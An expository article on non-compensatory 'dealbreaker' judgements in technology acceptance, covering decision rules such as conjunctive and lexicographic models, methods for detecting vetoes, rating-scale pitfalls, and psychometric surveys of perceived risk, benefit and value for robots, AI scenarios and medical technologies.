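# When a perceived risk rules out a technology whatever its benefits: non-compensatory judgement in technology evaluation

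## What it means for a risk to be a dealbreaker

People usually see both benefits and risks in a technology, and psychologists and economists distinguish two ways of combining them into a judgement. In compensatory judgement, enough benefit can make up for any level of risk on offer. In non-compensatory judgement, there is a level of risk past which no benefit on offer makes the technology acceptable. A risk that has this effect is called a dealbreaker, or veto. A developer can win over people who compensate by making the product more useful, but must reduce the risk to win over people for whom it is a dealbreaker.

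Suppose a company asks a factory worker whether to install a collaborative robot, a machine that shares a workspace with people instead of standing behind a fence. She thinks it would spare her back and double the output, but could also crush her hand. She might say yes because the benefits outweigh the risk. She might say no because the risk outweighs the benefits, in which case a more useful robot could still change her mind. Or she might say no because no benefit would change her mind as long as the robot could crush her hand. In this last case, the risk is a dealbreaker. The two refusals sound the same, and the company can tell them apart only by offering more benefit and seeing whether she still refuses.

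### Risk, benefit and overall value

Researchers seldom test whether a better offer would change a person's mind; they mostly use rating scales. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges a technology to be, and perceived benefit is how useful they judge it to be. Either may differ from what an engineer would measure. Attributed value is the person's overall rating of the technology, from negative to positive, and researchers use it as a stand-in for acceptance. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026) measured each of the three with three short statements, which German participants rated from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (full agreement). One risk statement was "Interaction with collaborative robots harbours significant risks". Participants also rated, for example, whether the robots increase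 efficiency and productivity (benefit) and whether they are a positive addition to many workplaces (value).

A rating of overall value is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for whether someone would accept a technology, because no point on the scale marks where acceptance stops. A worker whose answers put a robot's overall value at 2 might accept it after one improvement or might never accept it, and her score would be the same in either case.

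In this literature, an attribute is any feature on which a person judges an option, and the two that matter here are risk and benefit. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (Brathwaite, Vij and Walker, 2017) takes its definition of compensation from the transport researcher Foerster, who wrote in 1979 that high satisfaction with one attribute makes up for low satisfaction with others. Non-compensatory rules, the paper adds, "do not always allow" this. The word "always" matters because someone with a dealbreaker may trade risk against benefit most of the time and stop only when the risk passes a certain point.

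The definitions include the words "on offer", which make the distinction relative to a range of benefits, because people can only turn down what someone has offered them. Researchers can observe a respondent refusing every benefit in a questionnaire, but they can only conjecture, sometimes with good reason, that the respondent would refuse every conceivable benefit.

### The rules people might follow

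The standard compensatory rule, the weighted sum, multiplies each attribute's score by its importance and adds the results, with risk counting as a negative. *Consider or Choose?* (2023), a paper on how customers narrow down the products they will look at, includes an accept-or-reject version in which the customer keeps a product if the sum is zero or more.

Under a conjunctive rule, a person accepts an option only if it passes the cut-off on every attribute. A cut-off is the level of an attribute beyond which she rejects the option, or at least marks it down heavily. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, gives the example of choosing airline pilots, where an applicant cannot make up for poor eyesight by being clever. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, trace the idea to H. M. Johnson in 1935, by way of a 1951 work by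 Coombs. Brathwaite and colleagues credit Coombs and a 1964 paper by Dawes.

In 1970 Einhorn fitted the conjunctive rule to data by approximating its sharp steps with a smooth curve, which described certain decisions better than a weighted sum did. By Ogilvie's account, Einhorn's follow-up work found that the conjunctive model better described how students chose among jobs, but that the two models did equally well when university staff and students judged applicants for graduate school. Einhorn also suggested that people would turn to the conjunctive rule when accepting something bad has serious consequences, which bears directly on risky technology. Ogilvie tested this by asking people to rate 40 job applicants on the basis of six scores each, and telling some of them that mistakes were expensive. The conjunctive model caught up with the weighted sum when mistakes were expensive in one of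 his two experiments, but did not clearly outperform it in either.

Under a lexicographic rule, which is stricter about priorities, a person decides on the most important attribute alone and looks at the next only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. If risk comes first, the person chooses the safest technology and considers usefulness only when technologies are equally safe. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) points out that the rule becomes unreasonably rigid when differences are marginal. Someone who buys phones on price alone must turn down a slightly more expensive phone with a far better camera. Researchers therefore often regard the lexicographic rule as a rule of thumb and do not expect anyone to follow it exactly.

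*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) treats each option as a set of aspects. At each stage, the person choosing picks one aspect and eliminates every option that lacks it, until one option remains. A worker who starts with "cannot injure anyone" eliminates the factory robot before considering its output, but if she starts with "saves heavy lifting", the robot survives the first stage. In Tversky's original version, aspects are picked partly by chance, with weightier aspects more likely to be picked, so the same worker could reject the robot one day and keep it the next. Many later researchers dropped the element of chance and assumed a fixed order.

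Much of the evidence that people use such rules comes from studies of shopping, where it is fairly strong. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) describes a study in which people sorted descriptions of cars into those they would consider buying and those they would not. About 87 per cent took less than eight seconds per car, and independent judges concluded that 76 per cent had followed a simple rule. Such a rule makes sense for someone choosing from more than 350 models, who loses little by rejecting a good car unread. But the paper also lists conditions that make simple rules less likely, including having few alternatives and facing really new products with really new features. A person asked what she thinks of one new technology is in much the same position. If she vetoes it, she is probably not doing so to save effort,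 so the findings from shopping may not apply.

### Three technologies, three rules

Suppose a person scores three imaginary technologies for risk and benefit, each out of 10. Under the weighted-sum rule, she subtracts risk from benefit and accepts any technology that scores zero or higher. Under the conjunctive rule, she accepts a technology only if its risk is at most 6 and its benefit is at least 4. Under the lexicographic rule, she ranks the technologies from lowest risk to highest and uses benefit to break ties.

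| Technology | Risk | Benefit | Weighted sum | Conjunctive rule | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | 8 | 10 | +2, accept | Reject (too risky) | Third |
| Delivery drone | 5 | 6 | +1, accept | Accept | Second |
| Talking thermostat | 2 | 1 | −1, reject | Reject (too little use) | First |

Each rule leads to a different choice. The robot comes top on the weighted sum because its enormous usefulness outweighs its danger. Under the conjunctive rule, the robot fails on risk however useful it is, and only the unremarkable drone passes. Under the lexicographic rule, the winner is a gadget that hardly anyone would want.

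Small changes to the scores show another difference between the rules. If engineers reduce the robot's risk from 8 to 7, its weighted sum rises by a point, but the conjunctive rule still rejects it. If they reduce the risk to 6, the conjunctive rule accepts it. Until then, making the robot more useful would not change the conjunctive verdict.

The lexicographic column holds ranks because the rule by itself only orders the options. To turn that order into a yes or no, the person has to add a cut-off. Hauser and colleagues point out that an observer who then sees only which options she kept may be unable to tell whether she was following a lexicographic rule or a conjunctive one.

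### Weighing heavily, weakening, vetoing

A high risk can count against a technology with three degrees of severity. We can tell them apart by asking how much benefit the robot, with its risk of 8, would need to be just acceptable. If one point of benefit cancels one point of risk, the robot needs a benefit of 8.

A risk may weigh heavily. Suppose each point of risk now lowers the overall rating by one and a quarter points, so the robot needs a benefit of 10 to break even. This is still an additive model, meaning that risk and benefit each shift the overall rating by an amount that does not depend on the other. Every point of benefit still counts in full, but more points are needed to offset the risk.

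A high risk may instead make benefits count for less. Suppose each point of risk again lowers the rating by one point, but when risk is high the person counts each point of benefit at only four fifths of its usual value, perhaps because she has begun to doubt the advertised benefits. This is an interaction, because the effect of benefit on the overall rating depends on the level of risk, and it is a weakening interaction because high risk reduces that effect without eliminating it. The robot still needs a benefit of 10 to break even, as it did when risk merely weighed heavily, but raising its benefit from 5 to 10 now adds four points to the rating instead of five.

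A risk may instead rule the robot out. With a cut-off at 6, no benefit would be large enough to make it acceptable. The person may well agree that a more useful robot is better, and may even rate it higher, but she will still reject it.

Writers on technology acceptance often treat weakening and vetoing as the same thing by using "interactive" as a synonym for "non-compensatory". Brauner and colleagues do this at the end of their robot study, where they also call risk a "dealbreaker". The usage has some basis in algebra. A conjunctive rule joins its requirements with "and", which becomes multiplication in algebra, as Brathwaite and colleagues explain, and statisticians also write an interaction as multiplication. Earlier research methods also encouraged the usage. Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies*, note that researchers usually looked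 for non-compensatory judgement with Einhorn's nonlinear models. When a plain weighted sum fitted badly, a researcher had some reason to suspect that people were not compensating.

An interaction between risk and benefit is a reason to suspect a dealbreaker, but it doesn't establish one. In the weakening example above, the two interact and the danger makes the robot harder to accept, yet a benefit of 10 still compensates for the risk. Ogilvie fitted interaction models separately from the conjunctive model. The interaction models fitted best for a majority of his judges, even though the conjunctive model did no better than a weighted sum. However, he found no pattern in which interactions appeared and acknowledged that they might be spurious.

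The equation also fails in the other direction, because a judgement with no interaction can amount to a veto. Kohli and Jedidi show this for requirements that an option either meets or fails. If each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, a person with two requirements can multiply the scores and insist on a result of 1, or add them and insist on 2. She will accept the same options either way, even though the second rule is purely additive and so has no interaction.

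Extreme weights also make a weighted sum non-compensatory. Hauser and colleagues give an example in which a product either has or lacks each of three features, weighted 4, 2 and 1. The two lesser features add up to only 3, so they can never make up for the absence of the first, and the weighted sum behaves like a lexicographic rule. To exclude such cases, some researchers call a weighted sum compensatory only if no attribute's weight is more than a set multiple of any other's, typically four.

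Something similar happens to the robot if each point of risk cancels two points of benefit. The robot now needs a benefit of 16, but the scale stops at 10, so the person will turn it down at every level of benefit the researcher can describe, even though she gives each point of benefit full credit. Over that range her judgement is non-compensatory by the definition given earlier, and her refusals match those of someone with a strict cut-off. Only a benefit beyond the range could reveal the difference between them. For example, someone who refuses a risky vaccine against the common cold, whatever benefits its makers add, might take a vaccine with the same side effects during an Ebola outbreak.

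A large weight on risk may therefore come from a person who is reluctant to trade risk against benefits or from one who refuses to do so at all. *Exploring Product Solution Differences* (2016), an engineering paper on product design, shows how the two can be confused. When people chose by conjunctive rules and analysts fitted a compensatory model to their choices, they appeared as a distinct group with very large weights.

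For decades, market researchers have tried asking people directly where their cut-offs lie, with mixed results. According to Hauser and colleagues, respondents would name the features they found unacceptable and then "happily choose" products that had them.

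## The models, and what data would tell them apart

Because people often choose products with features they have just called unacceptable, researchers mostly infer people's decision rules from their ratings and choices. They write each possible rule as an equation, work out what pattern of answers it would produce, and look for that pattern in the data. The patterns are easiest to compare on a graph with benefit on the horizontal axis and overall value on the vertical axis. One line shows a low-risk version of the technology and another a high-risk version. The acceptance point is the lowest overall value at which the person says yes.

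### Equations for combining risk and benefit

The additive model is

V = a − bR + cB

Here V is overall value, R is perceived risk and B is perceived benefit. The constant a is the value of a technology with no risk and no benefit, b is the value lost with each point of risk, and c is the value gained with each point of benefit. Since c is the same at every level of risk, the two lines on the graph are parallel. With a = 0, b = c = 1 and an acceptance point of zero, the model is the weighted sum that gave the factory robot (risk 8, benefit 10) a score of +2.

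A product term lets the effect of benefit depend on risk:

V = a − bR + cB + dRB

An extra point of benefit now adds c + dR. If d is negative, benefit counts for less as risk rises, and the lines spread apart from left to right. Suppose a = 0, b = 1, c = 1.2 and d = −0.05. Each point of benefit then adds 1.1 at a risk of 2 and 0.8 at a risk of 8. The high-risk line still climbs, and it reaches the acceptance point at a benefit of 10. With d = −0.15, benefit would add nothing at a risk of 8, and the line would be flat. But extra benefit would then lower the value of a robot with a risk of 9, which makes little sense, so a product term is an awkward way to describe a veto.

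The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a multiplicative model in their 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives. For two attributes it comes to

U = k₁s + k₂u + (1 − k₁ − k₂)su

U is overall utility, from 0 to 1. The person's score for safety, s, runs from 0 for the most dangerous option to 1 for the safest, and the score for usefulness, u, runs from 0 for the least useful to 1 for the most useful. The constant k₁ is the utility of an option that scores 1 for safety and 0 for usefulness, and k₂ is the utility of one that scores 0 for safety and 1 for usefulness. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears and the model is additive. If they add up to less than 1, the lines spread apart. If both are zero, only the product su remains, so the most dangerous option has a utility of zero however useful it is, and its line lies flat along the bottom of the graph.

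A hard cut-off applies the additive model up to some level of risk, T, and rejects everything beyond it. A soft cut-off subtracts an extra penalty, p, for each point of risk beyond T:

V = a − bR + cB − p(R − T), when R is greater than T

The penalty is the same at every level of benefit, so the lines stay parallel, but the high-risk line is much lower. With T = 6 and p = 0.5, the robot still reaches +1 at a benefit of 10. With p = 2, it gets no higher than −2, so the person refuses it at every benefit on the scale. Economists estimate such models from people's choices.

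The table shows how value changes under each model as benefit rises from 0 to 10. In the multiplicative model, a risk of 2 corresponds to s = 0.8 and a risk of 8 to s = 0.2. The acceptance point for this model is 0.5 instead of zero.

| Model | Risk of 2 | Risk of 8 | Lines on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −2 to +8 | −8 to +2 | Parallel |
| Product term, d = −0.05 | −2 to +9 | −8 to 0 | Spread apart |
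| Multiplicative, U = su | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 | Spread apart from a shared starting point |
| Soft cut-off, p = 2 | −2 to +8 | −12 to −2 | Parallel, with the high-risk line entirely below acceptance |
| Hard cut-off | −2 to +8 | Reject throughout | High-risk line flat and below acceptance |

Some decision analysts build vetoes into their methods on purpose. Bernard Roy and colleagues began developing the ELECTRE methods in France in the 1960s to help firms choose among new activities. The analyst compares options in pairs. Option x counts as at least as good as option y if enough of the criteria, by weight, support it, unless x is worse than y on some criterion by more than a set amount, the veto threshold. For risk, the veto applies when

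Rx − Ry > v

where Rx and Ry are the risks of the two options and v is the threshold. Past that point, a graph of the method's support for x against its benefit is flat at zero. With v = 4, the robot cannot beat a manual process with a risk of 3, whatever its output. It could still beat an old press with a risk of 6, because the difference is only 2. The ELECTRE veto thus depends on what the technology would replace, whereas a cut-off at 6 rejects the robot in both factories. Later versions of the method let the objection grow gradually between a lower threshold and the veto threshold.

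### A strict test for a veto

To test for a veto, a researcher holds risk at a high level and raises benefit as far as the study allows. If participants still reject the option at the highest benefit, risk is a dealbreaker over the range tested. Acceptance that stays below the threshold and barely changes as benefit increases is also evidence of a veto, and gives some reason to think that even larger benefits would fail.

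A person can refuse a technology at every benefit on offer and still value it more as the benefit rises. This happens under the soft cut-off with p = 2, where each point of benefit adds a full point of value. A flat line of value against benefit isn't a veto if it lies above the acceptance point, since the person already accepts the technology.

A study that applies this test needs to record where acceptance starts, for example by asking a yes-or-no question alongside the rating. It also needs to use benefits that people care about, because if the same increase in benefit has no effect at low risk, finding no effect at high risk is uninformative.

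Most studies ask only whether the product term differs from zero, which cannot tell a veto from a weakening interaction.

### Recoding risk as safety

Even a product term is easy to misread, because its sign depends on how the researcher labels the scale. If risk runs from 0 to 1, safety is S = 1 − R. Take a person whose judgements follow

V = −6R + 10B − 8RB

with benefit also running from 0 to 1. Replacing R with 1 − S gives

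V = −6 + 6S + 2B + 8SB

The coefficient of the product term has changed from −8 to +8, and the coefficient of benefit has fallen from 10 to 2. In general, d becomes −d and c becomes c + d. The predictions have not changed. Both equations give −4 for a technology with the highest risk and benefit, and 10 for one with the lowest risk and the highest benefit.

The coefficient of benefit changes because, in an equation with a product term, it is the slope of benefit only where the other variable is zero. Zero risk means a perfectly safe technology, while zero safety means the most dangerous one. The slope of benefit falls from 10 to 2 as risk rises, but the first equation's coefficient gives only the 10 and the second's only the 2, so a reader who saw just one equation might overestimate or underestimate how much benefit matters. On a scale from 1 to 7, zero is not a possible answer, so unless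 the researcher has shifted the scale, the coefficient describes a technology that nobody rated. Calculating the slope of benefit at a low and a high level of risk avoids the problem, because recoding doesn't change those slopes.

### Stretching the rating scale

Suppose a person rates four robots from 1 to 7.

| | Small benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3 | 6 |
| High risk | 1 | 2 |

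The larger benefit adds three points at low risk and only one at high risk, which looks like a weakening interaction. But it doubles the rating at both levels of risk. If the researcher takes logarithms of the ratings, benefit adds the same amount at both levels and the interaction disappears. Which version is right depends on whether the step from 1 to 2 reflects as large a change of attitude as the step from 5 to 6, and the researcher can't tell that from the ratings.

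Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, going 10 kilometres an hour faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 kilometres an hour, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60.

They were following up a warning by Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*. He took invented results in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another, and applied four possible relations between memory quality and the chance of a correct answer to the same results. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, vanished under another, and reversed under the last. If a researcher assumes only that a better memory produces a higher score, the only interactions sure to remain are those in which the plotted lines cross or touch.

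*Buy three but get only two* (2014) shows that when a study has two levels of each factor, it is always possible that the smallest of the three effects (two main effects and the interaction) comes from the rating scale. In the table above, risk shifts the average rating by 3 points and benefit shifts it by 2. The comparable figure for the interaction is half the difference between the effects of benefit at the two levels of risk, or 1. The interaction is the smallest effect, so it may come from the scale.

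The interaction predicted by a strict veto is harder to remove by rescaling than the one predicted by mere weakening. If both high-risk robots get a 1, no rescaling that keeps the ratings in order can make those two ratings different, so the interaction stays. Wagenmakers and colleagues nevertheless call this pattern "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on the two ratings being exactly equal. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't establish that they are. Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn against relying on scores at the end of a scale. Someone may dislike the more useful robot less but still give both a 1 because the scale goes no lower. A yes-or-no question or a scale with room at the bottom helps with this.

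Few researchers seem aware of the problem. When Wagenmakers and colleagues gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, examples to interpret, only four correctly recognised an interaction that rescaling could remove. Of the 66 interactions they found in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging*, only four clearly could not be removed by rescaling.

The general theory behind these checks is conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964 and the economist Gérard Debreu had reached independently. It uses only the order of people's judgements to test whether any order-preserving rescaling would make them additive. With three levels of risk and three of benefit, it can reveal an interaction even when no lines cross or touch. Suppose someone gives these ratings out of 10.

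| | Small benefit | Medium benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Medium risk | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| High risk | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An option with medium risk and small benefit scores 2, as does one with high risk and medium benefit, so going from small to medium benefit makes up for going from medium to high risk. Similarly, low risk with medium benefit and medium risk with large benefit both score 6, so going from medium to large benefit makes up for going from low to medium risk. If risk and benefit were additive on any scale, going from small to large benefit would therefore make up for going from low to high risk. It doesn't, because high risk with large benefit scores 3, while low risk with small benefit scores 5. Stretching the scale cannot remove this interaction. The ratings violate a condition called double cancellation. The basic theory doesn't allow for careless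 answers, so applying it to real ratings requires further statistics.

Experiments can also test whether an interaction is produced by the rating scale. Birnbaum (1974) studied how much people would like someone described by two adjectives, and found that a good trait counted for less when the other trait was bad. The interaction remained when he asked about disliking instead of liking, used a 20-point scale instead of a 9-point one, or had people draw lines of different lengths. When he asked about differences directly, people judged the gap between "loyal and understanding" and "loyal and obnoxious" to be about twice the gap between "malicious and understanding" and "malicious and obnoxious". Under an additive model, the gaps should be equal. A weakening interaction can therefore be real, but one set of ratings is not enough to show it.

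### Weighted sums fit too well

Researchers often defend an additive model on the grounds that it fits the data, usually measured by R-squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the model accounts for. Suppose a person with a strict veto on high risk rates nine technologies from 1 to 7 and accepts any that scores 4 or more.

| | Small benefit | Medium benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
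| Low risk | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Medium risk | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| High risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a researcher numbers the levels 1 to 3 and fits a weighted sum, the best equation is roughly V = 7.67 − 2.5R + 0.67B. Its R-squared is 0.87, which is high by the standards of most social science. But the equation adds two thirds of a point for each step up in benefit at every level of risk, including high risk, where benefit actually adds nothing. It also implies that a benefit of 5.75, about twice the largest on offer, would make the high-risk technology acceptable. A developer who relied on the equation would spend money on features that could never change this person's mind.

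*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) explains why weighted sums do so well. They closely approximate any rule under which a better score on one attribute improves the outcome whatever the other scores are, and most sensible rules come close to meeting that condition. Measurement error makes the approximation even better. With exact measurements, a conjunctive rule separates acceptable from unacceptable options along a boundary with a square corner. As the measurements get noisier, the best boundary becomes a curve and eventually approximates the straight line that a weighted sum produces. This applies to ratings of perceived risk and benefit, which are certainly noisy.

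His later paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson assigned values to ellipses by multiplying their size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. Every term in the formula was an interaction, but adding the three features with equal weights gave scores that correlated 0.97 with the assigned values (an R-squared of about 0.94).

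A good fit also doesn't show that the weights are right. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested models with random weights, fixing only whether each attribute counted for or against. When 10,000 such models predicted the grades of graduate students at Illinois, their average correlation with the actual grades was 0.51. Models that copied the weights of Illinois students who had made the same predictions averaged 0.50.

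The same thing happens with experts. In a paper on stockbrokers, Slovic describes a study of radiologists judging whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The radiologists' reading of one sign often depended on the others, yet a weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variability in their diagnoses.

Looking at where a model goes wrong is more informative. In the table above, the weighted sum predicts that the high-risk ratings will climb from 0.8 to 2.2 as benefit grows, but the person's ratings stay at 1. If hardly anyone in a survey rates a technology as both very dangerous and very useful, it is hard to tell whether the high-risk ratings climb with benefit or stay flat.

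### Averaging over people

Suppose 100 people all follow conjunctive rules and never trade risk against benefit. Eighty will tolerate a risk of 4, and 50 will tolerate a risk of 6. Fifty are satisfied with a benefit of 4, and 80 with a benefit of 8. If people's limits on risk are unrelated to their demands for benefit, the number who accept each technology is as follows.

| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 8 |
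|---|---|---|
| Risk of 4 | 40 | 64 |
| Risk of 6 | 25 | 40 |

Raising the risk from 4 to 6 loses 15 supporters, and then raising the benefit from 4 to 8 gains 15. In the totals, four points of benefit exactly compensate for two points of risk. But the 15 supporters gained are different people from the 15 lost, because all 50 people who refuse a risk of 6 still refuse it at the higher benefit.

The totals also show a weakening interaction, since the larger benefit adds 24 supporters at the lower risk and only 15 at the higher one, although no individual shows this weakening. Averages of ratings can mislead in the same way. If half of a sample vetoes a technology at high risk and the other half gives its benefits full weight, the average slope of benefit falls by half, just as it would if everyone discounted the benefits by half. The difference matters to a developer, because in the first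 case a better product can win over only half of the people.

Telling the models apart requires many judgements from each person. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, had each of 104 students judge 119 descriptions of possible Covid-19 vaccines, which was enough to fit the model to each student separately. For 83 of the students, the interaction ran in the same direction as in the averages, so the averaged result did not come from only a minority of them. This check is not possible with surveys that ask each person about one technology once.

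### Watching people decide

Different rules can produce the same answers, so some researchers study what people do before they answer. *Process-Tracing Methods in Decision Making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, 2017) defines process-tracing data as observations made over time before the decision. Researchers may record eye movements or ask people to think aloud. They may also use an information board, on which a computer hides each fact in a box until the person opens it.

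To work out a weighted sum, a person needs to know both the risk and the benefit of every technology. In a study that hides each rating in a box, a person with a dealbreaker can open the box for risk, see an 8, and go on to the next technology without looking at the benefit. Stopping there is evidence of a veto, and ratings alone can't provide it, though she might also stop because she is tired or in a hurry. Reading everything is weaker evidence against a veto, since a curious person may read about benefits that will make no difference to her. The way a study tracks what people read also matters, because people search more systematically when they have to open boxes than when a camera follows their eyes.

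When researchers compare such records with fitted models, they often find people combining rules. Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, had students choose repeatedly among four mobile phones and then describe their strategies precisely enough for someone else to apply them. Of the 31 students whose strategies were usable, 30 eliminated phones that failed on some attribute, and 22 of these also added up points. The strategies correctly predicted 73 per cent of the students' choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The reported cut-offs may be more precise than those the students used, because the experimenter pressed them for exact numbers.

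Two earlier studies gave different results on whether predictive accuracy can distinguish the models. In 1983 Larcker and Lessig asked people to judge the shares of 50 companies as possible purchases and then describe how they had decided. Models built from the descriptions predicted 84 per cent of the decisions, against 73 per cent for a linear model. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, fitted a compensatory model to choices among apartments and recorded how people said they were deciding. As the number of apartments changed, so did the attributes people used and the model's weights, much as the researchers had expected if people were switching rules. They had also expected the model to predict less accurately when people stopped compensating, but it did not, so predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

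How people decide also depends on whether they are asked to judge options or choose among them. In *The effects of response mode and importance on decision-making strategies*, Billings and Scherer compared people doing each task and found strong differences on every measure of how they decided. They concluded that researchers should not generalise from judgements to choices. Research on technology relies heavily on ratings, so its findings may not apply to choices. For example, a worker who rates ten robots one at a time may trade risk against benefit throughout, but if her employer asks her which one to install, she may start by ruling out the dangerous ones.

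## Surveys of perceived risk, benefit and overall value

Much of the research in which people rate technologies descends from a 1978 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues. They asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. This approach, which measures perceived risk and looks for patterns across many hazards, became known as the psychometric paradigm. Its best-known finding is that how people perceive a hazard depends in large part on how much dread it inspires and how new and poorly understood it seems. The researchers also asked how much risk people would accept, which is closer to the question of dealbreakers.

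Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online, using the same hazards and nearly the same wording. Some participants judged only each item's benefit to society, and the rest only the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as beneficial or twice as risky. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it would have to change. Dividing perceived risk by that factor gives the level of risk people would accept. For example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the participants who judged risks wanted them 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

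If people let benefits offset risks, they should accept more risk from more beneficial things. Fischhoff's group found a modest tendency to do this, with correlations of 0.42 among those who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. In the repeat study the correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither reliably different from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk (77) and a fairly low benefit (26), yet participants on average saw almost no need to make them safer.

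This doesn't show that people refuse to trade benefits against risks. The correlations compare 30 averages, and participants disagreed widely about how much safer each item should be. Agreement was 0.21 in one group and 0.28 in the other, where 1 means perfect agreement. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averages hide variation between people and make each person's judgements look more consistent than they probably are.

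The questions also gave participants no way to report a dealbreaker. They could say how much safer nuclear power would have to be (about two and a half times), but not whether cheaper electricity would make them accept the present risk. This is unfortunate because the list includes many things that people consider both dangerous and useful, which are needed to test for a veto and are scarce in more recent surveys. Nuclear power scored 64 for risk and 58 for benefit, fire fighting 56 and 59, and police work 54 and 61.

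### Why risky things look useless

One reason for the scarcity is that people who consider a technology risky usually also consider it less useful. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that this pattern held under two different measures. They concluded that people confound risk and benefit, and linked this to a person's overall evaluation of the technology. Someone who dislikes nuclear power may call it both dangerous and unnecessary because both answers express that dislike. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues later tested this explanation experimentally in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

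Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found something similar in the average ratings that 175 people gave to 84 products, technologies and activities in the late 1970s. Items that gave more pleasure or economic benefit had lower risk ratings, even after Gregory and Mendelsohn allowed for the expected number of deaths and for features such as harm to future generations. The link with pleasure was much stronger for technologies than for other items. They inferred that a risk rating is partly a "net" rating, from which people have already subtracted some of the benefit. If so, entering risk and benefit into an equation as separate quantities counts some of the benefit twice.

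The inverse relation does not appear in every survey. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between risk and benefit across their 30 items, and they report that the 1978 study found none either. This may be because each participant in those studies rated only risk or only benefit and was told to ignore the other. In most newer surveys the same person rates both within moments, so a general liking or dislike can affect both answers.

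The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can also make a dealbreaker hard to detect. Suppose a man believes that no machine should ever sentence a human being, however well it did the job. Asked in a survey how useful an AI judge would be, he answers "useless", because he has no use for something he would forbid. He rates the risk high and the benefit and overall value low, and a weighted sum fits his ratings perfectly. But he rates the benefit low because he rejects AI judges, and evidence that they are fast and accurate would not change his mind. An analyst might wrongly conclude from the ratings that he would accept AI judges if he saw more benefit in them.

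### Mapping AI and medical technology

Philipp Brauner and his group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have recently run several surveys in the psychometric tradition. In the largest, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), they asked 1,100 people, recruited to resemble the German population, about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. The scenarios were short statements such as "AI improves our health" and "AI determines warfare". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for personal risk, usefulness and overall value, each on a six-point scale. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral, and averaged them for each scenario.

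The participants took a gloomy view. The average scenario scored +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value, and only 16 of the 71 had a positive value. Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation with a product term. If the scales run from −1 to +1, it is

V = 0.01 − 0.49R + 0.67B + 0.14RB

Near the middle of the scales, ten more points of benefit are associated with about seven more points of value, and ten more points of risk with about five fewer. The equation accounts for 96.5 per cent of the variation in value across the scenarios. The product term does not differ reliably from zero, and its sign would mean that benefit counts for slightly more when risk is high, rather than less.

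Three further studies used the same method. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) put the 71 scenarios to 119 academic AI experts and compared their answers with those of the German public. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) used the scenarios with small samples from Germany and China. *Public perception of health technologies* (Brauner, Offermann and Ziefle, 2026) asked 193 people, most from Bulgaria and the rest from Germany, about 20 medical technologies ranging from plaster casts to robotic surgery.

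| Survey | Participants | Averages compared | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, German public | 1,100 | 71 scenarios | −0.49 | +0.67 | +0.14, not significant |
| AI, German public | 1,100 | 1,100 people | −0.36 | +0.70 | Not tested |
| AI, academic experts | 119 | 119 people | −0.20 | +0.62 | Not tested |
| AI, small German sample | 52 | 71 scenarios | −0.34 | +0.72 | +0.09, not significant |
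| AI, Chinese sample | 60 | 71 scenarios | −0.46 | +0.48 | −0.02, not significant |
| Health technologies | 193 | 20 technologies | −0.13 | +0.89 | Not tested |

Benefit has the larger weight in every row, but the difference is negligible in the Chinese sample, which shows that benefit need not dominate. The Chinese participants were also more positive about AI overall, with an average value of +20 compared with −12 among the Germans. The researchers recruited both samples from their own contacts, and most participants were young and highly educated, so the differences between them may be weak evidence about the two countries.

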